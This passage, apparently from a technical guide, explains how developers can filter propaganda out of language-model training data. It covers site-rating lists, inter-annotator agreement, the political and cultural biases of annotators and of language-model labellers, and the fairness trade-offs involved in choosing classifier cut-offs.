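Ratings apply to whole websites, so even with perfect ratings, a filter based on them removes accurate articles from low-rated sites and keeps mistaken ones from high-rated sites. In 2004 the *New York Times* told readers that some of its reporting on Iraq's supposed weapons hadn't been rigorous enough, but any filter that accepts the *Times* would keep its articles from 2002.

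A rating describes a site at one time, but a corpus can contain pages from many years. The Hairpin, an American women's site, closed in 2018, and a buyer later filled its old web address with AI-generated articles. If a filter excluded the address because the new site was rated low, it would also remove the original writers' work. The AI-generated articles would get through if the filter relied on an old high rating.

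Propagandists can evade a list by changing domains. NewsGuard sells updates partly because such sources "spin up new domains, shift web addresses". Updates help with the next crawl, but not with a corpus that a developer downloaded last year. A list works even less well against copying, since most of the Chinese state-coordinated text that Waight and colleagues found had spread beyond known government and news domains.

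The largest gap in these lists is that they leave out most websites. When NewsGuard started selling to AI companies, it rated the sites that accounted for 95% of online engagement with news in nine countries: the United States, Canada, Britain, Germany, France, Italy, Austria, Australia and New Zealand. It has since added sources, but the 12,765 websites it rates are still very few compared with the tens of millions of domains in Common Crawl.

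The developer has to choose what happens to unrated sites, and this choice can affect more text than the ratings do. If the filter keeps them, propaganda in languages with few rated sites stays in the corpus. If it removes them, the corpus loses most small newspapers and, in many languages, nearly all of the press.

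## Labelling documents when annotators and models disagree

Most websites aren't on any list, so a developer who wants to filter the rest of the corpus has to judge the text itself, usually with a classifier. Because the classifier learns to reproduce its annotators' judgement, a few thousand labelled articles can determine how billions of pages that no annotator has read are filtered.

### How annotators produce the labels

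Stefanovitch and Piskorski (2023), in *Holistic Inter-Annotator Agreement and Corpus Coherence Estimation*, describe a large labelling campaign in detail. About 40 people marked 23 persuasion techniques in roughly 1,600 news articles in English, French, German, Italian, Polish and Russian. The labels were for the 2023 edition of SemEval, a yearly contest for language-processing systems. A developer who wanted a propaganda classifier would go through much the same steps:

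1. The organizers choose the articles. In this campaign they mixed mainstream and "alternative" outlets with different political leanings.
2. They write guidelines that define each label and give examples. These ran to 60 pages.
3. They recruit and train annotators. Most were media analysts or linguists, and all were native or near-native speakers. They answered multiple-choice questions, labelled practice documents and discussed the results.
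4. At least two annotators label each document independently.
5. The annotators discuss their differences with a more experienced curator, who helps them settle on final labels. The organizers then look for near-identical passages that ended up with different labels in different articles.
6. The developer trains the classifier on the labelled texts.

The classifier usually learns only from the final label, so a passage that two annotators argued over for half an hour is treated the same as one they agreed on immediately.

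The choice of articles can bias a classifier before annotation begins. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles*, Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues (2019) built a dataset labelled with 18 propaganda techniques, which later lists extend. They used Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings to pick outlets, and 372 of their 451 articles came from 13 sites that it labelled propagandistic. One site, Freedom Outpost, supplied 133 of them. Most of the 13 are American right-wing or libertarian sites. The annotators marked techniques in every article, whatever its source, so the ratings didn't supply the labels. But the dataset gives a classifier many examples of how the American right exaggerates and few of how the left or a foreign ministry does.

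### Cohen's kappa

Suppose two annotators, A and B, read the same 1,000 documents and flag the ones they consider propaganda.

| | B flags | B passes |
|---|---|---|
| A flags | 60 | 60 |
| A passes | 60 | 820 |

The two annotators agree on 880 of the 1,000 documents (88%), most of which neither flagged. Each annotator flags 12% of the documents. If both flagged 12% at random, they would both flag 0.12 × 0.12 = 1.44% of the documents and both pass 0.88 × 0.88 = 77.44%, so they would agree on about 78.9% by chance.

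Cohen's kappa measures how far they got from chance agreement towards perfect agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here it is (0.88 − 0.789) ÷ (1 − 0.789), or about 0.43.

For a filter, agreement on the documents that might be removed also matters. Of the 180 documents that at least one annotator flagged, both flagged only 60, or a third.

Kappa also depends on how common the category is. If A and B still agreed on 88% of documents but each flagged half of them, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would rise to 0.76. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement measures, discusses how this kind of imbalance affects them. Researchers often give annotators a much higher proportion of propaganda than a random sample of the web would contain, so a good kappa in a paper may not hold for an ordinary crawl.

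Two measures of agreement between annotators are common in propaganda research. Krippendorff's alpha is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and it can handle many annotators who each label only some of the documents. Stefanovitch and Piskorski cite 0.667 as the recommended minimum. Gamma compares the passages annotators mark and allows for slight differences in where they start or stop.

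### Agreement in propaganda datasets

Da San Martino and colleagues hired professional annotators from a company in Sofia. In a trial, four of them labelled six articles independently, and their agreement on which passages to mark, measured by gamma, was 0.34. For the full dataset, two pairs of annotators each labelled about half of the articles. Before discussion, gamma was 0.30 for one pair and 0.34 for the other.

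Each pair then settled its differences with a third person. The annotators' original marks scored between 0.42 and 0.76 against the final labels. These figures were bound to be higher because the annotators had helped decide the final labels.

When only one annotator in a pair had marked a passage, it was kept after discussion 53% of the time. Da San Martino and colleagues conclude that annotators disagreed mostly because one of them had missed something, and much less often because they labelled the same passage differently. The 5,921 passages kept this way appear to make up most of the 7,485 in the finished dataset, so most of its labels would mark something that one of two trained annotators had not marked.

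Later datasets show a similar pattern. *SemEval-2020 Task 11* (2020) extended the collection to 536 articles, with an average gamma of 0.6. *ProBel* (2026) covers Arabic and English news. *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation* (2026) uses 1,266 articles about two major events in India, and its annotators met after each practice round to compare their reasons.

| Dataset | What the score compares | Measure | Score |
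|---|---|---|---|
| Da San Martino and colleagues | Annotators with each other | Gamma | 0.30 and 0.34 |
| Da San Martino and colleagues | Annotators with the final labels | Gamma | 0.42 to 0.76 |
| *SemEval-2020 Task 11* | Probably annotators with the final labels | Gamma | 0.6 |
| Stefanovitch and Piskorski | Annotators with each other | Alpha | 0.34 |
| *ProBel*, Arabic | Annotators with the final labels | Gamma | 0.55 |
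| *ProBel*, English | Annotators with the final labels | Gamma | 0.54 |
| Indian news | Annotators with each other | F1 on overlapping passages | 0.63 |

Scores on different measures aren't comparable, and the Indian figure comes from only 20 articles containing 46 marked passages. The entry for the 2020 contest is an inference. The four annotators of the 2019 dataset average 0.60 against the final labels but only 0.26 against each other when the technique's name must also match. A reader who sees only "0.6" could easily mistake agreement after discussion for agreement before it.

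Some techniques are much harder to recognize than others. Stefanovitch and Piskorski looked at cases where two annotators had marked almost the same words. When one had chosen "loaded language", they disagreed about the label only 4% of the time. For "whataboutism", which means answering a criticism by accusing the critic of something similar, they disagreed half the time. Commentators often call whataboutism a typical technique of Russian state media, so a developer might be tempted to rely on it.

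Stefanovitch and Piskorski attribute most of the disagreement to annotators who didn't follow the guidelines. Some media analysts had in effect replaced the project's definition of propaganda with their own. Some drew on what they already knew about a story, which the guidelines forbade, and some marked a passage because they thought its claim was false, although the guidelines didn't treat fact-checking as part of the job.

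A filter needs only one decision per document, which should be easier than marking exact words. In *Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection* (2025), three people labelled each tweet, and they agreed moderately well on broad categories but less well on specific ones. In *Exposing propaganda* (2024), six people labelled whole press articles, with agreement scored from 0 (a three–three split) to 1 (all six agreed). Average agreement was above 0.4 for every label, and 0.4 is only slightly better than a four–two split. The six agreed less about articles from alternative outlets, which are the ones a filter has to decide about, than about mainstream articles, partly because they hardly ever used labels such as "propaganda" for the mainstream ones.

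Agreement can be much higher in some settings. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) examined posts on a social network for AI agents. It defined "political" as a topic and "propaganda" as a way of communicating, and experts labelled the two separately. The experts and GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, reached substantial agreement, a term that usually means a kappa above 0.6. The separate definitions may have helped, but so may the choice of posts, since the researchers deliberately mixed propaganda with other material.

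As with ratings of websites, high agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right. Bassi et al. (2025), in *Annotating the Annotators*, had an expert review a campaign to label persuasion techniques, and found that agreement scores were a poor guide to whether the annotators had applied the labels correctly.

### Annotators' politics

Da San Martino and colleagues rejected crowdsourced labels partly because, in early trials, they noticed that people rarely recognized even clear propaganda when they agreed with it. They don't give figures for this. If they are right, a classifier trained on one side's labels would tend to flag the other side's propaganda.

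Two studies from 2026 measured the effect of politics on related labels. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, crowdworkers labelled social media posts about American elections. Their ideology was most strongly linked to the label "speculation" (Cramér's V of 0.27, where 0 is no link and 1 is a perfect one). Centrists and independents used that label most. "Conspiracy" had a much weaker link with party (0.07), and "satire" had no notable link. Only 34 people did the labelling, so the habits of a few busy workers could explain part of these results.

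*Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse* (2026) asked Democrats, Republicans and independents to label comments about COVID-19 vaccination. Party made a significant difference to how they classified a comment's subject, but not to whether they thought the writer had been vaccinated or regretted it. Yet Democrats and Republicans had a kappa of 0.51 for the subject label, the same as the whole group. An overall agreement score can therefore look normal even when one party uses a label differently, so a developer would have to compare how often each group applies each label to detect the difference.

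The best-known evidence concerns toxicity, not propaganda. In a 2022 study, Maarten Sap and colleagues asked Americans about their attitudes and then had them rate posts. More conservative annotators were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement, cites it among several studies that link political or racial attitudes to such judgements.

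A propaganda project should also expect its labels to depend on who reads the text. But the size and direction of the effect for anti-Black insults don't carry over to government press releases, because different loyalties shape how people read them.

Politics also explains only part of any disagreement. According to the survey *Beyond Consensus*, one study of four language tasks found that annotators gave inconsistent answers about a quarter of the time. The survey warns against assuming that a person labels as their group does on average. Recruiting one conservative and one liberal doesn't guarantee that a panel includes both sides' typical judgements.

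Few projects give outsiders enough information to check any of this. *Misleading through Inconsistency* (2025), a dataset of contradictory political statements, does report its annotators' politics. Of the 11 annotators, three called themselves left-wing, two rather left-leaning, three moderate and three rather right-leaning, and none chose a position further to the right.

### Country and language

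Translating the guidelines doesn't guarantee that annotators will apply them the same way. Stefanovitch and Piskorski compared languages and noticed cultural differences in what annotators counted as loaded language or name-calling. *POLAR* (2025), a multilingual collection of polarizing posts, used standard guidelines everywhere, but agreement still varied by language. It found that local politics and culture affected how people read the guidelines, especially where a term had no direct equivalent. Polarizing text isn't always propaganda, but a label such as "hostile narrative" would be just as hard to translate.

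Agreement between annotators also varies with the language of the document. *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) asked people to judge which side a text supported in a territorial dispute. For questions in Chinese, agreement (alpha) was 0.83 when the texts were also in Chinese and 0.44 when they were in English. The Korean results showed the opposite pattern, with 0.54 for Korean texts and 0.65 for English ones, so the study doesn't support a general rule that people should label text in their own language.

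Raters in one country can agree with each other but disagree with raters elsewhere. In *Identifying Distributional Perspective Differences from Colingual Groups* (2020), Chinese, Japanese and English raters agreed moderately within each group, but the Chinese and Japanese ratings were closer to each other than to the English ones. A developer who hired only English speakers could get an acceptable agreement score (alpha) and never learn that others would have judged differently.

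None of these projects asked groups of annotators from different countries, such as Russia, Ukraine, China and the United States, to mark the propaganda in the same war reporting. A developer planning a multilingual filter could do this with a few hundred translated articles.

### Language models as annotators

Developers increasingly have a large language model label the examples, because it costs much less than hiring people. Horych, Mandl and colleagues (2025) tried this for media bias in *The Promises and Pitfalls of LLM Annotations in Dataset Labeling*. Models can also be more consistent than people. *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (2025) cites a study in which GPT-4 labelled political stance and sentiment more reliably than people did. But a biased model will also apply its bias consistently, and to many more documents than one person could read.

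In *LLMs as annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025) used four models from OpenAI and Meta to repeat an experiment that other researchers had run with ten human coders. The models labelled 200 statements about immigration, taken from Austrian election manifestos, as positive, negative or neutral towards immigration. One version of a statement might begin "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy", while others named one of four parties after "We".

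Adding the name of the far-right Freedom Party made the models 17.2 percentage points more likely to call the same statement negative, and naming the Greens made them 13.9 points more likely to call it positive. The human coders also reacted to these two parties, but only the models reacted to the centre-left and centre-right ones. Telling the models to ignore party labels didn't remove the effect.

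A party's name can help a reader who knows the party guess what a vague phrase like "modern and objective" means. But if a classifier used the name to label propaganda, it could count an article as propaganda because of the party it quotes. That would bring back the speaker definition, when the classifier was supposed to judge techniques or truth.

Agreement between the models and the human coders, measured by alpha, ranged from 0.43 to 0.56. Each model's agreement across its own ten runs was much higher, with most scores close to or above 0.8. Getting the same answer from one model several times is therefore weak evidence that people would give that answer.

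Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, compared two American models (OpenAI's o3-mini and xAI's Grok 2), a Chinese one (DeepSeek Reasoner) and a French one (from Mistral). Each model wrote 50 short statements on each of 24 topics, such as lockdowns, healthcare and the war in Ukraine. All four then rated how far they agreed with each of the 4,800 statements ten times, which produced 192,000 ratings. In one round they were not told the source, and in the other nine they were given a supposed author, such as "a person", "a person from China" or another model.

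When the text had no named source, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of models. That doesn't show that the models are neutral, since they were rating text that they or similar models had written. They disagreed much more about Taiwan's sovereignty, where DeepSeek's average agreement was 92% with its own statements and 56% with Grok's.

All four models agreed less with statements when they were attributed to "a person from China". On international relations, agreement fell from the unattributed version by 24 points for DeepSeek, 14 for Grok, 3 for o3-mini and 5 for Mistral, though Mistral's drop wasn't statistically significant. DeepSeek's agreement with one statement supporting Taiwanese independence was 85% when the statement was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". The explanation it generated was that a Chinese person would be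 expected to support the One-China principle.

Germani and Spitale think the models associate people with their government's position and give lower scores to statements that don't fit it. The effect extends beyond China. Grok scored a statement in favour of universal public healthcare at 95% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from the USA". On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek and Mistral gave slightly higher agreement scores when the statement was attributed to a Chinese author and slightly lower ones when it was attributed to an American.

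The models were rating agreement, not labelling propaganda, so these numbers can't be turned into error rates for a filter. The mechanism could still work against dissidents. A model that expects Chinese authors to repeat the official line might treat an exile's article as suspicious because the article departs from that line. A developer can check for this by labelling a sample twice, once with the byline and outlet and once without, and looking at every document whose label changes.

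Even a simpler label can depend on the model. In *Beyond the Link* (2025), several models labelled international news articles as political or non-political. Most did well, but Llama labelled noticeably more articles political than human coders did. If a filter checks only political pages for propaganda, that first label affects how many pages it can remove.

All of these results come from models at least a year old, and newer ones may behave differently. Developers most need a test that gives the same articles, in several languages, to current American, Chinese and European models and compares their propaganda labels. Earlier experiments on bilingual chatbots compared the answers the chatbots wrote, not how they classified other people's text.

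### What hate-speech tests add

The largest comparison of automated systems concerns hate speech. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) tested seven systems on more than 1.3 million artificial English sentences. They directed the same insults, many with calls for harm, at each of 125 groups of people, and included positive and neutral sentences to check for false positives.

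OpenAI's moderation service gave attacks on "woke people" an average score of 0.42, while Mistral's gave them 0.94. For attacks on Christians, scores ranged from 0.59 to 0.97. These gaps partly reflect different scales, since OpenAI's service flags sentences that score above about 0.40 and Mistral's flags those above about 0.63.

Different scales can't explain all of the disagreement, however. Mistral's service gave scores above 0.99 to positive sentences about white nationalists, while OpenAI's gave them about 0.02. Fasching and Lelkes infer that Mistral's system reacts mainly to the group named, and OpenAI's to what the sentence says about it. Without its developer noticing, a propaganda classifier could similarly react to the words "Kremlin" or "Pentagon" whatever the article says about them.

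Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels*, looked at whether a written definition can fix such problems. They tested nine models on five datasets with different definitions of toxic, hateful or offensive text. Models did better when their own description of the concept was already close to the dataset's definition. Better instructions corrected only 34.8% of the labels models had got wrong without them. The models also followed definitions that were wrong for the task, and were just as confident when they did.

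The exact figures are for toxicity, and Fasching and Lelkes's are for artificial sentences, so they don't measure how often two systems would disagree about a newspaper article. If anything, propaganda should be harder to label, because models' training data contains more conflicting uses of the word. A developer who defines it as "text scripted by a government" should check that the labelling model isn't flagging angry opinion columns instead.

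### Settling a disagreement

Developers still have to turn conflicting labels into training examples, and the rule they use to combine the labels can matter more than the guidelines. In the kappa example, a developer gets 180 propaganda examples by counting every document that either annotator flags, but only 60 by requiring both to flag it.

*Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) separates disagreement that better instructions would remove from disagreement that comes from annotators' identities and values. A clearer guideline should help someone who confused "doubt" with "name-calling". But if two people understand the guideline and still differ over whether a speech exploits fear, more training may only teach one to imitate the other.

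Suppose ten annotators read two newspaper columns, one against sending weapons to Ukraine and one in favour. Seven annotators support sending weapons and three oppose it. Each group considers the column it disagrees with propaganda and the one it agrees with fair comment.

| Rule | Column against deliveries | Column for deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Propaganda | Acceptable |
| Expert ruling | Depends on the expert | Depends on the expert |
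| Keeping the spread of labels | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Equal weight for each camp | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Majority voting takes little effort and works well when mistakes are random, because a careless label rarely wins. The mistakes here, if they are mistakes, aren't random. Both camps behave in the same way, but the classifier is trained to label only the minority's column as propaganda, and its training data doesn't show that three people objected.

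Most of the propaganda datasets use some form of expert review, in which an expert can overrule a majority that has misread the guidelines. The minority's view survives if the expert finds the reasons for it convincing. But the decision then rests on very few people, who may not agree either. Stefanovitch and Piskorski could compare two of their curators, whose alpha was 0.59, well above the annotators' 0.34 but below the recommended minimum.

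Keeping the spread of labels means training the classifier to predict the share of annotators who would flag a document. The minority view remains in the data, but it may not change the outcome. A cut-off of 0.6 removes the column against deliveries and keeps the other, as a majority vote would. A cut-off of 0.8 keeps both. This approach also needs many labels per document, because two annotators can produce only shares of 0, 0.5 or 1.

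Giving the camps equal weight treats the two columns alike, however many people each camp has. It also gives each of the three opponents more than twice the influence of a supporter, and someone has to decide which camps to include. A developer could weight by party, nationality or language and get a different answer each time. If a tiny group that believes an invented story counts as a camp, its members can keep the filter from removing that story.

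Projects often decide whose labels count without describing the decision as political. Stefanovitch and Piskorski used agreement scores during labelling to remove low-performing annotators. This is a sensible way to catch people who click at random, but someone who carefully and consistently disagrees with the others also gets a low score. A propaganda project should therefore read a sample of a low-scoring annotator's labels before removing that person.

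Some researchers don't ask annotators to decide whether a text is propaganda. Icard and colleagues' study of Storm-1516 relied on reports that linked particular websites to the operation. The reports came from VIGINUM, a French government agency that tracks foreign online interference, and Insikt Group, an American company's research team. Evidence about who ran the sites is easier to dispute on the facts than a reader's impression of the text. But that evidence depends on what the two organizations investigate, and VIGINUM won't supply examples of French government propaganda because it looks for foreign interference.

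Whichever rule a developer chooses, it costs little to store each annotator's original labels and some information about their background. The developer can later apply another rule and see which documents' labels change. If the developer keeps only the final labels, nobody can tell a unanimous decision from a six-to-four vote.

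## Setting the cut-off and checking errors by political side

After training a classifier, the developer has to choose the cut-off. A lower cut-off removes more propaganda but also more acceptable text, so the developer is deciding how many acceptable pages to give up to remove one more page of propaganda.

### What a cut-off costs

The Chinese part of CulturaX contains 189.5 million documents, including 3.1 million that Waight and colleagues matched to state-coordinated media. Suppose a developer uses a classifier with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% to remove those 3.1 million. The classifier catches 2.8 million of them, but it also flags 5% of the other 186.4 million documents, which is 9.3 million. Only 23% of the 12.1 million documents it removes are state-coordinated.

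A better classifier with the same recall but a false positive rate of 1% would wrongly remove 1.9 million documents and have a precision of 60%. The developer can't get that result just by raising the cut-off, because a higher cut-off also lets more state-coordinated text through. The table uses invented error rates to show how one classifier might perform at three cut-offs.

| Cut-off | Recall | False positive rate | State-coordinated documents removed | Other documents removed | Precision |
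|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90% | 5% | 2.8 million | 9.3 million | 23% |
| 0.8 | 60% | 1% | 1.9 million | 1.9 million | 50% |
| 0.95 | 30% | 0.1% | 0.9 million | 0.2 million | 83% |

Lowering the cut-off from 0.95 to 0.8 flags about 1.8 other documents for each additional state-coordinated one. Lowering it again, from 0.8 to 0.5, flags eight for each additional one. A developer who chooses 0.5 is accepting that trade-off, even if nobody at the company has calculated it.

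Statistics can't determine whether eight is too many. Courts face a similar choice when they use scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, cites estimates that missing a future offender does between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much harm as wrongly flagging someone. Propaganda has no accepted estimate of this kind, and supporters and opponents of a government would probably give very different ones.

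The same cut-off can also work well on one subject and badly on another. For documents about Communist Party plenums, almost a quarter of which match state-coordinated media, 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate would give a precision of 85%, compared with 23% for the whole corpus. The 85% figure is probably too high, because independent articles about a plenum use much of the same official vocabulary, so the classifier would wrongly flag more than 5% of them.

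### Three ways to be even-handed

Suppose the developer divides political documents into two camps, such as supporters and opponents of a government. "Even-handed" could mean at least three things:

- Equal removal rates: the filter removes the same share of each camp's documents.
- Equal false positive rates: the filter removes the same share of each camp's acceptable documents.
- Equal precision: the same share of the removed documents is propaganda in each camp.

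A filter usually can't satisfy all three, though each sounds reasonable. This conflict became widely known in 2016 through COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organization ProPublica found that among defendants who didn't reoffend, COMPAS had rated black people as high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that its high-risk ratings were about equally precise for both groups.

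Both findings were correct. Chouldechova showed that they follow from a difference in how many people in each group reoffended, which was 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white ones. The following equation connects the measures:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

For a propaganda filter, p is the share of a political side's documents that are propaganda. TPR is the true positive rate (recall), FPR is the false positive rate, and PPV is the positive predictive value (precision).

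The equation comes from counting documents. If a camp has N documents, the filter correctly flags TPR × p × N of them. At 80% precision, it produces one false positive for every four correct flags, and in general it produces (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives per correct flag. Multiplying this ratio by the number of correct flags gives the number of false positives. Dividing that number by the camp's (1 − p) × N acceptable documents gives the false positive rate.

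Suppose each camp has 100,000 documents. Propaganda makes up 2% of camp A's documents and 10% of camp B's, and the filter has 80% recall and 80% precision in both. The filter wrongly removes 400 of camp A's 98,000 acceptable documents, or 0.4%, and 2,000 of camp B's 90,000, or 2.2%. An acceptable document from camp B is therefore more than five times as likely to be removed as one from camp A.

The developer can make a different measure equal, but then the others differ:

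| What is equal | Documents removed (A, B) | Precision (A, B) | False positive rate (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, at 80% | 2%, 10% | 80%, 80% | 0.4%, 2.2% |
| False positive rate, at 1% | 2.6%, 8.9% | 62%, 90% | 1%, 1% |
| Removal rate, at 5% | 5%, 5% | 40%, 100% | 3.1%, 0% |

The first two rows assume 80% recall. The last row assumes a perfect classifier, which scores all propaganda above all acceptable text, but equal removal rates still give a poor result. Camp A has only 2,000 propaganda documents, so the filter also has to remove 3,000 acceptable ones to reach the 5% removal rate, while half of camp B's propaganda stays in the corpus.

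*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for the scores themselves. It set three conditions: a given score should mean the same probability of being propaganda in both groups, acceptable documents should have the same average score in both, and so should propaganda. A classifier can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if propaganda is equally common in the two groups. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it also applies to scores given by human readers.

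Equal false positive rates seem the best starting point for a propaganda filter, because they give careful writers in both camps the same chance of losing an article. But the developer should also report recall, because a filter can achieve equal false positive rates by missing most of one side's propaganda. In the example, with precision still at 80%, the filter would have a false positive rate of 0.5% in both camps if it caught all of camp A's propaganda but only 18% of camp B's.

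All of these measures depend on the labels being correct, but annotators often disagree. Suppose half of what the annotators called propaganda in camp B was really fair comment. The developer would still measure a false positive rate of 2.2% for camp B, but the true rate would be 6.3%.

### When neutral rules affect one side more

A filter that applies the same standard to both political sides will still remove more from the side that publishes more propaganda. The best-known evidence for this kind of effect comes from social media. *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) describes a study of Twitter that Mosleh and four colleagues published in *Nature*.

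Researchers selected 9,000 Twitter users who had shared election hashtags in October 2020, half of them #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group. The Trump group had also shared about four times as many links to low-quality news sites.

Fact-checkers' politics could have influenced which sites counted as low-quality, so the researchers used two sets of ratings for 60 sites, one from eight professional fact-checkers and one from a politically balanced sample of the public. Both gave the same result. According to Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?*, the public sample had 970 people, and the difference remained when the researchers used only the Republicans' ratings. The full sample also rated the *New York Post* and the *Daily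 Mail* fairly highly, so it wasn't simply marking down right-leaning outlets.

The researchers concluded that unequal suspensions aren't enough to show that a platform is biased. A biased platform could have produced the same numbers, so they didn't show that Twitter was fair. The users in the study were unusually political, and it began during an election that many Trump supporters would soon call stolen. Reason suggests that after the 2016 election Democrats were probably more likely to share dubious explanations for their defeat.

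The *New York Post* called the study "fake science". A column in The Columbian replied that the researchers hadn't judged the sites' quality themselves. But *Study*, an article in the right-wing magazine The New American, pointed out that fact-checkers and journalists had sorted the 60 sites into mainstream, hyper-partisan and fake news. This objection is reasonable, because even a balanced panel can rate only the sites on its list, so it couldn't correct for the omission if the list left out unreliable sites popular with the left.

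*Nature* also rejected a critique by the political scientist Clifford Bob, who writes on his page *unpublished goodies* that the basic premises of such research have major flaws. In a critique of another study, on American views of the war in Ukraine, he objects that the researchers classified scholarly disagreements as misinformation. Annotators could easily make the same mistake when labeling propaganda.

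The Twitter study judged whole websites rather than individual posts. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) avoided this problem in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* by using Community Notes, which are corrections that users of X (formerly Twitter) write for posts. X shows a note only if users who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful.

Renault and colleagues examined 218,382 notes that users proposed between January 2023 and June 2024. Of these, 60% were on posts by Republicans. Among the 19,569 notes that reached the required agreement, 70% were on posts by Republicans, 2.3 times as many as on posts by Democrats. Democrats posted more on X overall, so the number of posts from each party doesn't explain the gap.

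This is stronger evidence that the two parties' posts differed, because no professional fact-checker decided what was misleading. But volunteers choose which posts to write notes on, and nobody checked a random sample of posts from each side, so the figures can't be used to calculate a false positive rate for either party.

A developer whose filter removes more text from one side can't infer from this research that the filter is fair. The studies cover mostly American misinformation, and the balance between the sides could be different for propaganda, in another country or ten years later. To know whether the filter is fair, the developer has to measure how often it misjudges text from each side.

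### What earlier filters removed

Most published checks of training-data filters measure only how much text the filters remove from each group. Two studies from 2021 and 2022 showed that even filters with no political purpose can affect groups unequally.

To build the C4 corpus, Google deleted every page containing a word on a list of obscene terms, reducing the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) found that this disproportionately removed text in African American English and text about LGBTQ+ identities, including pages that weren't obscene.

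The word list removed 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens, so the deleted pages were on average more than three times as long as the rest. This makes sense, because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word. A propaganda filter that deletes any page with one suspicious phrase would remove long reports and histories more often than short posts.

Quality filters can also favor writing from some social groups over others. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter OpenAI had used for GPT-3, an earlier language model. The filter favored text resembling Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit. When the researchers ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers, it gave higher scores to articles from larger schools and from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas. Its scores also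 didn't correspond to ratings of how factual news sources are.

The filter's scores also depended on subject and style. Opinion pieces about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points. Urban and highly educated areas of the United States tend to vote Democratic, so such a filter could change a corpus's political balance without using any political labels, though the study didn't measure whether it did.

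Stranisci and Hardmeier also broke down their filter results by people's gender and origin. The table shows the share of mentions that three of their seven filters removed.

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscene-word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Toxicity classifier (FastText) | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Quality filter trained on pages popular on Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

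The word lists and toxicity classifiers removed mentions of women at higher rates than mentions of men, while the quality filters did the opposite. Some of the difference may reflect what the pages contained, since the occupation the harm filters removed most often among Western women was pornographic actor. As with the Twitter suspensions, removal rates alone can't show whether a gap comes from differences in the text or from mistakes by the filter.

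Filters with the same purpose also flagged different sentences. Another toxicity tool, profanity-check, flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the FastText classifier flagged. A developer who finds an imbalance in one propaganda classifier therefore can't assume that another has the same one.

### Choosing a baseline

Even a precise count of removed documents needs to be compared with the political content of the training data. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) estimate that content in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* They sampled English documents from the training data of three open model families, including Olmo 3, and used two language models to label each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. When the models disagreed, one of them, Google's Gemma 4, broke the tie.

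In the main Olmo 3 corpus, 3.8% of documents were classified as left-leaning and 2.2% as right-leaning. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all six datasets. The ratio ranged from 1.7 to 2.6 in the pretraining data and from 4.5 to 6.3 in the data used for later training.

On American news articles that people had labelled, the classifier found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, which suggests that the study undercounts left-leaning text. It also labelled 14% of neutral articles left or right. It must mislabel ordinary web pages much less often, since it flagged only 6% of the whole Olmo 3 sample. But if it mislabelled just 1% of neutral pages, about a sixth of the documents it flagged would be mistakes. A separate check based on the known leanings of news sites also found more left-leaning than right-leaning text, so that finding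 is more certain than the ratios.

Ceron and colleagues then tested whether models' opinions resemble the opinions in their training data. They used eight policy positions:

- expanded environmental protection
- a liberal society
- a liberal economic policy
- an open foreign policy
- an expanded welfare state
- law and order
- a restrictive financial policy
- a restrictive migration policy

Another language model labelled documents in the training data as supporting or opposing each position. The score was the number of supporting documents minus the number of opposing ones, divided by their total, so it could range from −1 to 1. The researchers tested the models on 239 statements from European voting guides, such as one calling for free childcare at least three days a week. They collected 2,160 answers to each statement by varying the wording and repeating the question.

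Across the eight positions, the scores for models and their training data had an average correlation of 0.88 over seven model-dataset pairs. The correlation for one pair, which included the older Pythia model, wasn't statistically significant.

The correlation of 0.88 could arise even if the training data did not shape the models' opinions. Each correlation is calculated from only eight points. The pretraining corpora's scores also have an average correlation of 0.96 with each other, so a model's opinions would probably correlate well with a corpus it was not trained on. The scores could also reflect the leanings of the language model that labelled the documents.

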